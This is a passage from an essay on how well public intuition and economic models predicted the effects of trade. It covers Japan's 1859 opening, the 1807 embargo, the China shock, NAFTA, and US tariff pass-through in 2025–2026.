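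The beer game shows that acting inside a system is not enough either. Participants in the sugar factory saw the result of each decision before making the next one. Beer game players waited weeks of game time for a result that also depended on three other people, so it was hard to tell which of their own decisions had caused it.

### Forrester and the world model

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, founded the field that produced the beer game. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that people often understand the parts of a social system well but cannot work out how the parts behave together, which he thought a computer could do. People look for a cause close to the symptom, and the policy they choose may make matters worse. His computer model of a city implied, for example, that building cheap housing could deepen poverty by using up land that businesses might have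 occupied and attracting more people than the city had jobs for.

Forrester then applied the method to the whole planet. In *World Dynamics* (1971), he linked population, investment, food, pollution and natural resources, and most versions of the model ended in some form of decline. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not based the relationships on data. Modest changes in the model's assumptions about technology, population or resources could turn collapse into continued growth. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread how the model's parts worked together.

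The beer game supports Forrester's view of the mind, since people who understood every rule of a simple supply chain still could not manage it. But as Nordhaus objected, a computer model's results still depend on the modeller's intuition if its assumptions are guesses, even though the computer traces their consequences without error. Trade models are open to the same criticism.

### From a game to a country

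Noussair and colleagues tell sceptics that their laboratory does not imitate the world economy, but they argue that a general theory should work in simple economies as well as complicated ones, so one that fails in the laboratory is not general. This is a good reason to run the test, but we learn less from a success than we would from a failure, because the experimenters supplied the conditions that the theory requires. Labour could switch from Y to Z with a few keystrokes, and its owners received a fresh supply every period. The experiment did not include workers who would struggle to change industries, such as a 55-year-old steelworker, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how often real economies meet the theory's conditions.

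Sterman also compares the game more directly with real industry. Between 1947 and 1987, American production of materials swung more widely around its trend than production of consumer goods did, much as factories' orders swung more than retailers' in the game. He thinks real firms collectively overshoot probably because they cannot see what their competitors have ordered or are building, rather than because managers forget their own orders. Workers who retrain after a factory closes may face the same problem, since they can see that computing jobs pay well but not how many other people have just enrolled on the same course.

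Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that ordinary voters make larger mistakes than the students in their experiment, because real policies are more complicated than a game with four outcomes. Politicians and journalists could explain the indirect effects, but they may gain more by repeating what their audience already believes. Real voters also have less chance to learn. The students who changed their minds about the tax could play five rounds in a few minutes, under rules that stayed the same. A country that raises its tariffs waits years for the full effects, and by then wars, recessions and new technology have also changed the economy.

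## Historical episodes of opening, closing and import competition

Noussair and colleagues could run the same economy with and without a tariff, but historians cannot. The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade at all, which is hard to test historically because nearly every country has always traded. Two episodes come close to testing it. Foreign warships forced a closed country to open, and a trading country shut its own ports.

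### Japan opens its ports

From 1639 Japan's rulers admitted only a few Dutch and Chinese ships a year. An American naval squadron arrived in Tokyo harbour in 1853, and Japan signed a treaty in 1858 and opened its ports on 4 July 1859. The Western powers held Japan's import tariffs to 5 per cent or less. By the early 1870s imports per head had grown about a hundredfold.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used prices from the last years of isolation to work out how much Japan gained from trade. In a simplified version of their method, a bale of silk costs as much as 2 bolts of cotton cloth in closed Japan, but foreigners will trade 3 bolts for it. Japan exports 10 bales and receives 30 bolts. The silk was worth only 20 bolts at the old Japanese prices, so Japan gains 10 bolts.

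The sign of this sum tests the theory. If Japan had exported goods that used to be expensive at home and imported goods that used to be cheap, the sum would have been negative. It was positive in each of the eight years from 1868 to 1875. Its size is an upper limit on the gain, because silk may get harder to produce as more people make it. If making each of the last few bales means giving up 2.5 bolts of cloth, Japan gains less than 10 bolts.

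The sum came to about 0.22 ryō per person (the ryō was a gold coin), in a country where income per head was probably between 2.5 and 3.8 ryō. Bernhofen and Brown conclude that trade would have raised Japanese income in the early 1850s by at most 8 or 9 per cent. Richard Huber had estimated 65 per cent in 1971. He relied on urban workers' wages, and his period ran into the later 1870s, when Japan had begun to import Western technology as well as goods.

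The new estimate also has a weakness, because nearly two-thirds of the 0.22 ryō comes from woollen cloth and muskets, whose old prices are uncertain. Japan had no sheep and its gun-making had stagnated, so Bernhofen and Brown had to infer these prices from the small amounts that the Dutch and Chinese had brought in. Goods with recorded Japanese prices contributed only about a sixth of the total, and in two of the eight years their contribution was negative. The theory's prediction covers a country's trade as a whole, so those negative contributions do not refute it, but the evidence for it is weaker than eight positive results suggest.

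The estimate also doesn't show who gained. Cheap foreign yarn and cloth forced as much as a fifth of the labour force out of cotton textiles and into other work. Raw silk production more than doubled within ten years. Yet the historian Osamu Saito, whose research Bernhofen and Brown cite, found that real wages did not rise and may have fallen substantially, and that urban day labourers may have lost half of theirs. Japan also went through high inflation and a revolution in those years, so trade may not have been the cause. Still, a labourer who thought the opening had made him poorer could have been right while the country as a whole gained.

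### America closes its ports

In December 1807 Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Jefferson hoped to protect the ships from the British and French navies, which were seizing neutral vessels, and to hurt Britain enough to make it stop. The embargo lasted 14 months. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) reports that the prices of America's main exports, such as cotton and flour, fell by about 27 per cent within six months, because farmers could not ship them. Import prices eventually rose by about a third.

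At those prices, the goods that Americans had imported in 1807 would have cost $47 million more than their exports and shipping services would have earned. Irwin subtracts about $14 million, mainly because some imports still arrived and because people could switch to other goods. The remaining $33 million is about 5 per cent of national income. He had to guess how much people switched, and his estimates range from about 4 to 6 per cent. An earlier draft, *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2001), put the cost at 8 per cent.

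Imports were then about an eighth of American income. The formula of Arkolakis and colleagues, with that import share and an elasticity of 5, gives a loss of about 2.6 per cent from ending trade altogether. The embargo cost roughly twice as much, even though some trade continued. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a country has had time to adjust, but Americans had little more than a year.

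Merchants in New England and farmers in the states to its south lost the most from the embargo. Some manufacturers gained, including Philadelphia's makers of carpets, glass and soap, who no longer faced British competition. In February 1809 the House of Representatives, which had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45, voted 82 to 33 against keeping it.

Both episodes support economists' view that countries gain from trade. They are less useful for judging a modern trade agreement, because a country that already trades has most of these gains. The first imports to reach a closed country include things it can't make at all, such as woollen cloth in Japan, while a new agreement mostly makes existing imports a little cheaper. Today's factories also depend on imported parts, so a modern embargo might do more damage than Jefferson's did. Neither study includes what a country learns from foreigners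 over several decades, which Bernhofen and Brown think probably matters much more than the gains they measured.

### Chinese imports and 722 local economies

China's rise as an exporter tested a different claim, that an open economy adjusts smoothly to new competition. Chinese goods rose from 0.6 per cent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 per cent in 2007, with the fastest growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 per cent. Automation could have caused much of that fall, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that Chinese imports caused it.

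Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 "commuting zones", groups of counties within which most people live and work. Some zones specialised in furniture, toys or clothing, which China exported heavily, and others in products it hardly sold. Each zone's exposure to Chinese imports depends on its mix of industries. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers has 2 per cent of the country's furniture jobs. Its share of the increase is $200 million, or $2,000 per worker.

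Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which could help American factories too. To separate this from China's growing ability to produce, Autor and his co-authors predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. A boom in demand for sofas in Ohio should not affect how many sofas China sells to Spain. A boom in every rich country at once would still distort the results, but dropping industries where that seemed likely, such as steel and computers, barely changed them. They also found little sign that the exposed zones had been losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, before imports from China surged.

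Each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. The table compares a zone more exposed to imports than three-quarters of zones with one less exposed than three-quarters, between 2000 and 2007.

| | High-exposure zone relative to low-exposure zone |
|---|---|
| Number of factory workers | 4.5% lower |
| Share of people in work | 0.8 percentage points lower |
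| Average weekly earnings | 0.8% lower |
| Unemployment, disability and income benefits per head | 2 to 3.5% higher |

People did not leave the affected areas in noticeable numbers. Many claimed disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Disability payments in these areas rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for workers displaced by imports. Blinder rightly complained that this programme reaches few of them.

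The study covers goods, while the 2004 quarrel was largely about services such as call centres and software testing. Autor and colleagues cite research by Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler, who found that sending service work to China and India between 1996 and 2006 had minimal effects on Americans' jobs and earnings. Mankiw's critics were therefore right that foreign competition was doing serious damage in some American towns, but most of the damage came from imported goods rather than offshored services.

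### Places recovered before people did

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows individual workers through official earnings records from 2000 to 2019, so it can show whether the damage lasted, which a study ending in 2007 can't. A zone with exposure one standard deviation above average lost about one in seven of its factory jobs by 2019.

After 2010, jobs outside manufacturing grew quickly in the exposed zones. For every 100 working-age residents in 2000, a zone with that much exposure had lost 1.4 factory jobs by 2019, relative to an average zone, but had gained 3.5 other jobs. More than half of these were in health care and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. Most of the new jobs were in industries that pay similar workers less than manufacturing does.

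The number of jobs can rise while the share of people in work falls. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults, 700 of them employed. If it loses 14 factory jobs and gains 35 others, 721 people have work. But if 50 more adults now live there, the share in work has fallen from 70 to 68.7 per cent. Something like this happened in the exposed zones. Their employment rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 than it would have been with average exposure, and about 1 point lower in 2019, although the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

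Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Many went to young people who were still in school in 2000 and to immigrants starting their first American jobs. Most of the net gain in employment went to college graduates. By 2019, people who had worked in factories in 2000 were nearly as likely to be employed as similar workers elsewhere, but they had worse jobs. Those on low pay in 2000 were less likely to have moved into the best-paid third of earners, and some in the middle had fallen into the bottom third.

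Factory workers in areas exposed to import competition became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places where work disappeared. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling house prices may have encouraged people to stay. They also found that much of the decline in factory work came from young men without degrees never taking factory jobs, rather than from older workers leaving them. A count of layoffs, like the one the government began in 2004, would not include these men.

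### From local gaps to a national total

All of these figures compare one place with another, so they cannot give the effect on the country as a whole. Suppose an exposed town and an unexposed town start out alike, and later the exposed town has 10 fewer jobs for every 1,000 people. Any of these could have happened:

| Exposed town | Unexposed town | Gap | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
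| −5 | +5 | 10 | 0 |
| −15 | −5 | 10 | −20 |

In the second row, trade has moved jobs without destroying any. The unexposed town might have gained work because China bought its exports, because its factories could buy cheaper parts, or because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates when the exposed town slumped. Cheaper goods help people in both towns, so comparing the towns leaves out the main benefit of the imports.

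In 2013 Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated 1.53 million American factory jobs between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the decline. This total assumes the first row. They defended the assumption by pointing to China's large trade surplus, which meant that Americans' purchases from China had grown much faster than their sales to it. The total is conservative in one respect, because it counts only the roughly half of import growth that they could attribute to China's own development. Counting all of it would roughly double the figure. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Autor and three others, included job losses at suppliers and local shops and estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs of all kinds between 1999 and 2011.

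Other economists dispute the totals. In *US Exports and Employment* (2019), Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu estimated that jobs created by growing American exports to the whole world largely offset those lost to Chinese imports up to 2007. But many of those exports would have grown without China, so their result is a better guide to the effect of trade in general than of Chinese competition. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), found that about 40 per cent of the factory job losses came from workplaces that stayed open but switched to activities such as research, management or wholesaling. Well-educated cities gained many service jobs this way, while much of the Midwest and South gained few. Nearly all of these researchers agree that the exposed places lost factory jobs, but they disagree about how many jobs appeared elsewhere.

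Economists need a model to estimate the effect on national income. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, uses one with 50 states and 22 industries. In their model, China's growth from 2000 to 2007 eliminated about 550,000 American factory jobs but raised overall US welfare by about 0.2 per cent. *Slicing the Pie* (2023), by Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi, also found a small average gain, but some groups of workers lost up to five times as much as the average person gained.

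The first of these models assumes that people eventually move to where the work is, but Autor and his colleagues did not find such movement in the records for 2000 to 2019. They think their evidence better fits models with less movement, such as Galle's, so the small national gain does not depend entirely on that doubtful assumption. But the gain is only 0.2 per cent, and a modest error about joblessness could wipe it out.

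### What economists had expected

During the 1990s, American economists argued about whether trade with poor countries was holding down the pay of less-skilled workers, as the Stolper–Samuelson theorem suggests it could. In *Trade, Jobs and Wages*, published in Scientific American, Krugman and Lawrence (1994) argued that the real causes of America's wage problems were domestic. By 2000 most economists agreed that new technology was the main cause of rising inequality. According to VoxEU's *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect*, they reached this consensus mostly because they doubted that trade was large enough to explain the rise, and direct evidence about technology played little part.

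Krugman revisited the reasoning in *Globalization: What Did We Miss?* (2018). In the mid-1990s, rich countries' imports of manufactured goods from developing countries were worth only about 2 per cent of their national income. He still thinks that was too little to have changed relative wages by more than a few per cent. The estimate was reasonable for its time, but it depended on imports staying small, and they later grew.

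Before the local studies appeared, Krugman (2008) had already pointed out that Chinese factory workers earned about 3 per cent of American pay, and that the effects of trade on inequality might now be considerably larger than in the early 1990s. In the University of Melbourne's *Paul Krugman*, he puts more weight on speed. He says that spending 3 per cent of national income on Chinese goods matters in the long run, but that going from 1 to 3 per cent in a few years is far more disruptive, and that economists had not seen this as a possibility.

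Economists in the 1990s also overlooked local losses because they debated how trade affected broad groups, such as workers without degrees, across the whole country. A loss that is tiny when averaged over such a group can still ruin a town that makes furniture. Krugman, in a passage quoted in Angry Bear's *On What We Missed About Globalization*, credits Autor, Dorn and Hanson with shifting attention to local labour markets and calls this "a new and important insight".

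This was new to trade economists, but labour economists already had much of the evidence. By 1993 they knew that workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less, and by 2000 they knew that less-educated people rarely left depressed areas. Trade economists could have expected trouble from the specific-factors model, in which workers are stuck in one industry, but they mostly used models in which people could move.

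Not everyone thinks economists had much to apologise for. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, argues in Equitable Growth's *Globalization* that trade did not lower the pay of less-skilled Americans between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. According to Noahpinion's *delong vs krugman on globalization* (2018), he blames the harm of the 2000s on mismanagement of the national economy rather than on imports. Stronger national demand would probably have helped displaced workers find jobs, because losing a job does more lasting damage in a recession. But every commuting zone had the same central bank, so national policy alone can't explain why the zones facing Chinese competition did worse than the rest.

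### Forecasts for the North American trade agreement

The North American Free Trade Agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico is a better test of forecasts because both sides made predictions before it took effect in 1994. Ross Perot, a businessman who ran for president in 1992, predicted a "giant sucking sound" of jobs leaving for Mexico. In a 1993 book, he and Pat Choate wrote that 5.9 million American jobs were at risk.

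American factory employment instead rose from about 16.8 million at the end of 1993 to 17.6 million in 1998, and unemployment fell from 6.5 per cent to about 4 per cent by 2000. Both might have improved more without the agreement, so these figures don't prove that it destroyed no jobs. But a loss of 5.9 million jobs, Perot's figure, is very hard to believe. Fewer than 6 million Americans were unemployed in 2000, so unemployment would have had to fall to zero without the agreement.

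Economists did better at predicting NAFTA's effects on jobs, but they predicted its effects on trade badly. Timothy Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA* (2005) found that three leading models had drastically underestimated the growth in trade among the three countries and had largely failed to predict which industries would be most affected. One reason is that such models scale up existing trade, so they predict very little additional trade in products that the countries barely traded before. Much of the actual growth came in these products. Some of the growth had causes other than NAFTA, such as the collapse of the Mexican peso at the end of 1994.

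Failing to predict which industries trade will affect also means failing to predict who will lose. Early research by John McLaren and Shushanik Hakobyan, cited by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found no substantial effects on local labour markets but slower wage growth in the exposed industries. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Jiwon Choi and colleagues, 2024) later found large and lasting job losses, relative to other counties, in counties that had depended on industries vulnerable to Mexican competition. Perot's prediction, though wrong for the country as a whole, would have been roughly right for some textile towns.

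### Was the public right for the right reasons?

The table scores the expectations of the 1990s against the evidence from both the agreement and the growth of Chinese imports.

| | Most economists | Perot and much of the public | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: national income | A gain | Divided | Probably a small gain |
| Direction: number of jobs | Little change, or a rise | A fall | No sign of a large fall from the agreement; disputed for China |
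| Size of the harm | Small and brief | Large | Large and lasting in exposed places, small for the whole country |
| Who loses | Less-skilled workers everywhere, slightly | Workers in industries that face imports | Mainly workers in exposed industries and places, especially the low-paid |

Economists were closer on national totals, while the public was closer on who would be hurt and how badly. But a correct forecast is only useful for the next case if people can use the reasoning behind it to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the public's record on making that distinction is weaker.

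In 1996, 68 per cent of Americans told pollsters that companies sending jobs overseas were a major cause of the economy's troubles. At the time, China supplied no more than about 2 per cent of the manufactured goods that Americans bought, and the large surge in Chinese imports was still five years away. Many people gave similar warnings about Mexico in 1993, Chinese goods in the 2000s and Indian call centres in 2004. Only Chinese goods caused large and widespread harm. People who expect damage every time will be right when it happens, but they can't predict when it will.

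Comparing countries reveals the same problem. Imports from China grew quickly in most of the rich world, but the effects on jobs differed in ways that someone looking only at imports would not have predicted. Autor and colleagues report that job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which greatly increased their own sales to China. In Japan, areas that specialised in the industries with the fastest-growing Chinese imports *gained* jobs, because their firms used cheap Chinese parts and exported more. Predicting these differences would have required considering exports and parts as well as competing imports.

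Daschle told the Senate that displaced workers could not simply retrain and move on, and this part of the popular argument held true after many kinds of layoffs, in several decades and countries. It concerns how people cope with losing a job, so it doesn't depend on whether imports are good or bad for the country, and it applies equally to a town that lost its main employer to a machine. Taking it into account would have improved economists' forecasts about trade with China. But it does not imply that blocking imports would bring the old jobs back, an approach the United States began to try on a large scale in 2018.

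## The US tariffs of 2018 to 2026 as a test of both sides

The tariffs of Donald Trump's two presidencies are an unusually good test of lay intuition and formal models, because the public and economists both made predictions beforehand. Pollsters asked the public how the tariffs would affect prices and production, and economists published forecasts within days of the main announcement. Some results came quickly, since researchers can now track the prices of several hundred thousand products daily.

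### The tariffs and their legal status

In 2018 and 2019 Trump taxed imported steel and aluminium and a wide range of Chinese goods. The tariffs of his second term were much broader. On 2 April 2025, which he called Liberation Day, he announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country, with higher rates for many. The new tariff on Chinese goods soon reached 125 per cent but stayed there for only about five weeks. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that the average tariff rate set by law rose from about 3 per cent in January 2025 to about 16 per cent in September.

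Most of the increase rested on an emergency-powers law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs. The government is now refunding the money. The refunds amount to nearly half of the tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Chinese news report *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (Caixin, 2026). Tariffs under other laws, including some from 2018, remain in force (McClelland and Wong, 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*). Trump replaced the illegal tariffs first with a temporary surcharge on all imports and then, in July, with tariffs that he justified as a response to forced labour abroad. On 25 November his administration announced another round, on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much industrial capacity.

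Estimates of the average US tariff rate in late 2026 differ. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, puts it at 11.2 per cent, up from 2.5 per cent in January 2025, and expects the November round to raise it to 13.9 per cent (정 2026, *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*). The Tax Foundation puts it at 12 per cent (Rainey 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). Krugman gives only about 7 per cent (2026, *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*). He stresses exemptions and importers' workarounds, so his figure is probably closer to what importers actually pay.

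### What the public expected

*The Upcoming Trump Tariffs* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2025) reports a survey of about 13,500 Americans in the weeks before Trump returned to office. On average, they expected tariffs of 35 per cent on Canada and Europe, 42 per cent on Mexico and 50 per cent on China. They also predicted how prices would change over the next year. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2026) measures how far prices in large shops had moved from their earlier trends by October 2025, seven months after the first big tariff increases.

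| | Expected | Measured by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tariff on imported goods | about 40% | 23.8% |
| Price of imported goods | +11% | +6.2% |
| Price of American-made goods | +13% | +3.6% |

People expected prices to rise more than they did, but they also expected much higher tariffs. Their forecasts imply that the price of imported goods would rise by about 0.27 per cent for each percentage point of tariff, and the measured rise was about 0.26 per cent. The match is partly luck, because individual guesses varied widely and the two studies cover different goods and periods. Still, the average American had a fair idea of how strongly tariffs affect the retail price of imports.

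People also correctly expected American-made goods to cost more, although they wrongly expected those prices to rise more than import prices. The increase is an indirect effect, because the tariffs don't tax American goods, so a person who thought only about direct effects would have missed it. People may have reasoned that American firms would face less competition and pay more for imported parts, or they may simply have expected everything to get more expensive. The survey can't show which.

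The public did much worse on production. On average, people expected the tariffs to raise the output of American firms by 17 per cent, and supporters of both parties expected an increase. Some may have meant only "a lot", since people often give percentages that are far too high. In 1996, for example, the public's average guess at the unemployment rate was about four times the true figure.

The parties disagreed more about who would pay. Asked about a hypothetical 20 per cent tariff, Democrats thought American consumers would pay two-thirds of it. Republicans thought consumers would pay about 40 per cent and foreign producers almost as much, according to UChicago News' *What effect will Trump's tariffs have on the U.S. economy?*

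After Liberation Day, voters in both parties grew pessimistic. In a HarrisX poll of more than 1,850 registered voters, 72 per cent expected higher consumer prices, including 62 per cent of Republicans, and 71 per cent expected a short recession. InvestmentNews' *Americans split on Trump's trade tactics as growing majority brace for impact* reports that the results came out just as the White House paused many of the tariffs for 90 days.

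Headline figures like these depend on how many supporters of each party a poll includes. *The 2025 US Tariffs* (Stantcheva and Tham, 2025) reports a survey of 1,505 people about what a tariff is, who benefits from it and how the new ones would affect their own households. The sample matched the country on age, sex and income, but 54 per cent had backed Trump in 2024 and 39 per cent Kamala Harris, a far wider gap than in the election. Comparing answers within each party, as Stantcheva and Tham do, is safer than using the overall average.

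### What economists expected

Most forecasters also expected economic harm. Jo notes that financial institutions raised their estimates of the chance of an American recession. JPMorgan put the chance of a global recession at 60 per cent. The International Monetary Fund cut its forecast for American growth in 2025 from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. The Yale Budget Lab calculated that all the tariffs announced by 2 April would raise consumer prices by 2.3 per cent, costing the average household $3,800 a year.

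No recession followed in 2025, and the economy grew by about 2 per cent, so the growth forecast was quite accurate. The recession forecast is harder to judge, because an event with a 60 per cent chance should fail to happen four times in ten. JPMorgan also lowered its estimate in May, after the United States and China cut their tariffs on each other.

The price forecast was much too high for the tariffs eventually imposed. By one estimate, those in force in November 2026 will raise prices by 0.6 per cent in the long run, or about $900 a household. Lower tariffs explain much of the difference. In April 2025 the Yale Budget Lab expected the average rate to rise by about 20 percentage points, but by late 2026 it had risen by less than 9. Forecasters and the public therefore made a similar mistake, more in predicting Trump's policy than in predicting the effects of a tariff.

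### Who paid at the border

Tariff pass-through at the border is the share of a tariff that shows up in the price the importer pays. If a 10 per cent tariff raises that price by 9 per cent, pass-through is 90 per cent, and the foreign seller has absorbed the rest by charging less. Researchers estimate pass-through by comparing price changes for goods whose tariffs rose a lot with price changes for goods whose tariffs rose little.

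Most of them find that Americans paid nearly all of the 2025 tariffs. Amiti and colleagues put the American share at about 90 per cent. Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *America's Own Goal*, estimate 96 per cent, and Azzimonti and Titcomb (2026), in *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025*, find a share close to 100 per cent. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, estimate 94 per cent for 2025 and 80 per cent for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, according to a summary in the Takshashila Institution's *Who paid for the Liberation Day Tariffs*. Foreign sellers may have absorbed a little more of the tariffs over time. An earlier study by Amiti and others put the American share at 94 per cent for the first eight months of 2025 but 86 per cent by November, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank.

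The trade economist Caroline Freund reaches a very different result in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*. She estimates that foreign exporters absorbed 40 to 50 per cent of the tariff increases, and her preferred figure for the American share is 53 per cent.

Freund's analysis differs from the other studies mainly in that she weights each combination of product and country by the value of its trade. The others mostly give every combination the same weight. As she explains in her WITA column, *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a textile code with $300 of imports a year then counts as much as passenger cars, with $82 billion.

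A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of average can matter. Ten countries sell lamps to America. One sells $91 million worth and cuts its price enough to absorb half the tariff. The other nine sell $1 million worth each and absorb none of it. The average share of the tariff that Americans pay is 95 per cent if each country counts equally, but about 55 per cent if countries are weighted by sales.

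In Freund's data, 1 per cent of products account for more than half the value of imports, and the largest supplier of a product typically has about half the market. These large suppliers made the biggest price cuts when tariffs rose. Exporters of Chinese toys and dolls cut their prices by 22 per cent after a tariff increase of 28 percentage points, and South Korean carmakers cut theirs by 12 per cent after an increase of 22 points. A supplier with a large market share has more to lose and often a bigger profit margin to cut.

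Weighting by value is better for finding out who bears the total bill. But Freund measures prices by dividing the value of a shipment by the quantity, so the measured price can also fall because Americans are buying cheaper versions. Suppose an importer buys equal numbers of $20 and $10 lamps, then after the tariff buys three $10 lamps for every $20 one. The average price falls from $15 to $12.50, but no seller has cut a price and the importer has worse lamps.

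Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta's *Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (2026) provides evidence of such switching. It found that each country's price for a given product did not fall in response to tariffs, so importers paid the full amount. The average price of a product across all countries did fall, because importers moved towards cheaper and lower-quality versions. In *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, Durante and York think Freund's method removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. They add that some "foreign exporters" are subsidiaries of American companies, which lose money when those subsidiaries cut prices.

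The share Americans pay is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest of these estimates is above half. Trump's repeated claim that other countries pay the tariffs is wrong on every estimate, though foreigners may pay some of the cost. If Freund is right, America can influence world prices, as the large-country argument for tariffs requires. She does not conclude that the tariffs made the country better off, since they also distorted trade and invited retaliation.

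### From the border to the shop

Pass-through looks much lower in retail prices than at the border. Cavallo and colleagues estimate that up to 24 per cent of the tariff had reached retail prices by October 2025, and Amiti and colleagues put the figure at about 26 per cent after a year. The retail and border percentages have different bases, so the retail estimates don't show that Americans paid only a quarter of the tariffs.

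Suppose an American shop buys a lamp from a foreign maker for $40 and sells it for $100. The other $60 covers transport, rent, wages and profit, and the tariff does not apply to it. A 20 per cent tariff adds $8 to the shop's cost. If the maker keeps its price at $40 and the shop passes on the full $8, the lamp sells for $108. Americans have paid the entire tariff, but retail pass-through is only 40 per cent, because the retail price has risen by 8 per cent and the tariff is 20 per cent. If the shop instead raises its price by $5 and gives up $3 of profit, retail pass-through falls to 25 per cent, but Americans still pay the entire tariff.

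Low retail pass-through therefore cannot show whether Freund or the other researchers are right. Freund suggests that shop prices rose so little partly because exporters cut their prices. But the same could also have happened with full pass-through at the border, if American shops accepted lower profit margins. Assuming full pass-through at the border, Cavallo and colleagues estimate that American consumers bore up to 43 per cent of the tariffs and American firms the rest. On that estimate, Republicans were roughly right about the consumers' share but wrong about who would pay most of the remainder.

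Cavallo and his co-authors collected daily prices for 359,104 products from the websites of five large American retailers, and worked out each product's country of origin and tariff. Prices began to rise within days of the first big announcement in March 2025, when shops were still selling stock that had entered the country untaxed, so retailers were evidently raising prices in anticipation. Cheaper versions of a product rose faster than expensive ones, so poorer households probably faced more inflation. The tariffs had added about 0.76 percentage points to consumer prices by October. Inflation was 3 per cent in September and would have been close to 2.24 per cent without the tariffs.

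Amiti and colleagues used the official consumer price index, which does not separate imported goods from American ones. They therefore first estimated how tariffs affected prices at the border and at American factories, then how far those changes reached the shops. A 10 per cent tariff on everything raises the price of consumer goods by about 2.6 per cent over a year:

| Cause | Contribution to the price rise |
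|---|---|
| Imported goods cost more | 1.7 points |
| American producers pay more for imported parts and materials | 0.77 points |
| American producers face less foreign competition and raise their margins | 0.17 points |

The second and third causes, which work through American-made goods, account for 36 per cent of the total. They take nine to twelve months to build up, so a shopper or researcher who checked prices after three months would have missed most of their effect. The calculation compares goods more exposed to tariffs with goods less exposed, so it leaves out anything that moves all prices together, such as a change in interest rates.

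The two studies give different explanations for why American goods became more expensive. Cavallo and colleagues found that the prices of American products competing directly with taxed imports rose at almost the same time as the prices of the imports, which suggests that sellers took advantage of weaker competition. Amiti and colleagues estimate that more expensive parts mattered more than four times as much as weaker competition. Both could be right if shops reprice a whole shelf at once and factories raise their prices later.

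To study the effect on goods prices, other economists at the Federal Reserve use records of what each industry buys from others to calculate how much a tariff should add to the cost of each good. Minton, Ray and Somale compared such calculations with the price rises that followed, in later work that Amiti and colleagues cite. Cavallo and colleagues say their estimate agrees with the Federal Reserve economists' earlier predictions. This agreement is a success for fairly simple models, although the calculations leave out the increase in American firms' margins.

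The earlier tariffs raised retail prices much less. Comparable estimates of retail pass-through for 2018 and 2019 stayed below 5 per cent after a year, although importers paid most or all of those tariffs at the border. American firms must have absorbed most of the cost. A shopper who saw no change in prices and concluded that foreigners were paying would have been wrong, but could not have discovered this in the shop.

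### Production and factory jobs

Factory output did not rise by anything close to the 17 per cent the public expected, and factory employment fell during 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The quick boom that many people anticipated did not happen. This does not prove that protection cannot create jobs, because employment might have fallen further without the tariffs and new factories take years to build.

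One reason is that American factories also buy imports. A tariff on foreign lorries helps an American lorry maker, but tariffs on steel and vehicle parts raise its costs. Gopinath and Neiman measure this with a "production tariff", the tax on all of a firm's production costs that would hurt it as much as the tariffs on its inputs. The Takshashila Institution reports that this production tariff rose in 2025 by about 1 percentage point for American manufacturing as a whole and by 3.9 points for makers of heavy lorries. Of the industries where it rose by more than 2 points, 86 per cent raised prices faster than usual.

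The public's forecasts are inconsistent. People expected American goods to become more expensive, which costlier parts would cause, but they also expected output to rise sharply. Research that Jo's team showed to participants found no new jobs in the industries protected in 2018 and 2019, and that finding should have made anyone cautious.

### Why the effects were milder than forecast

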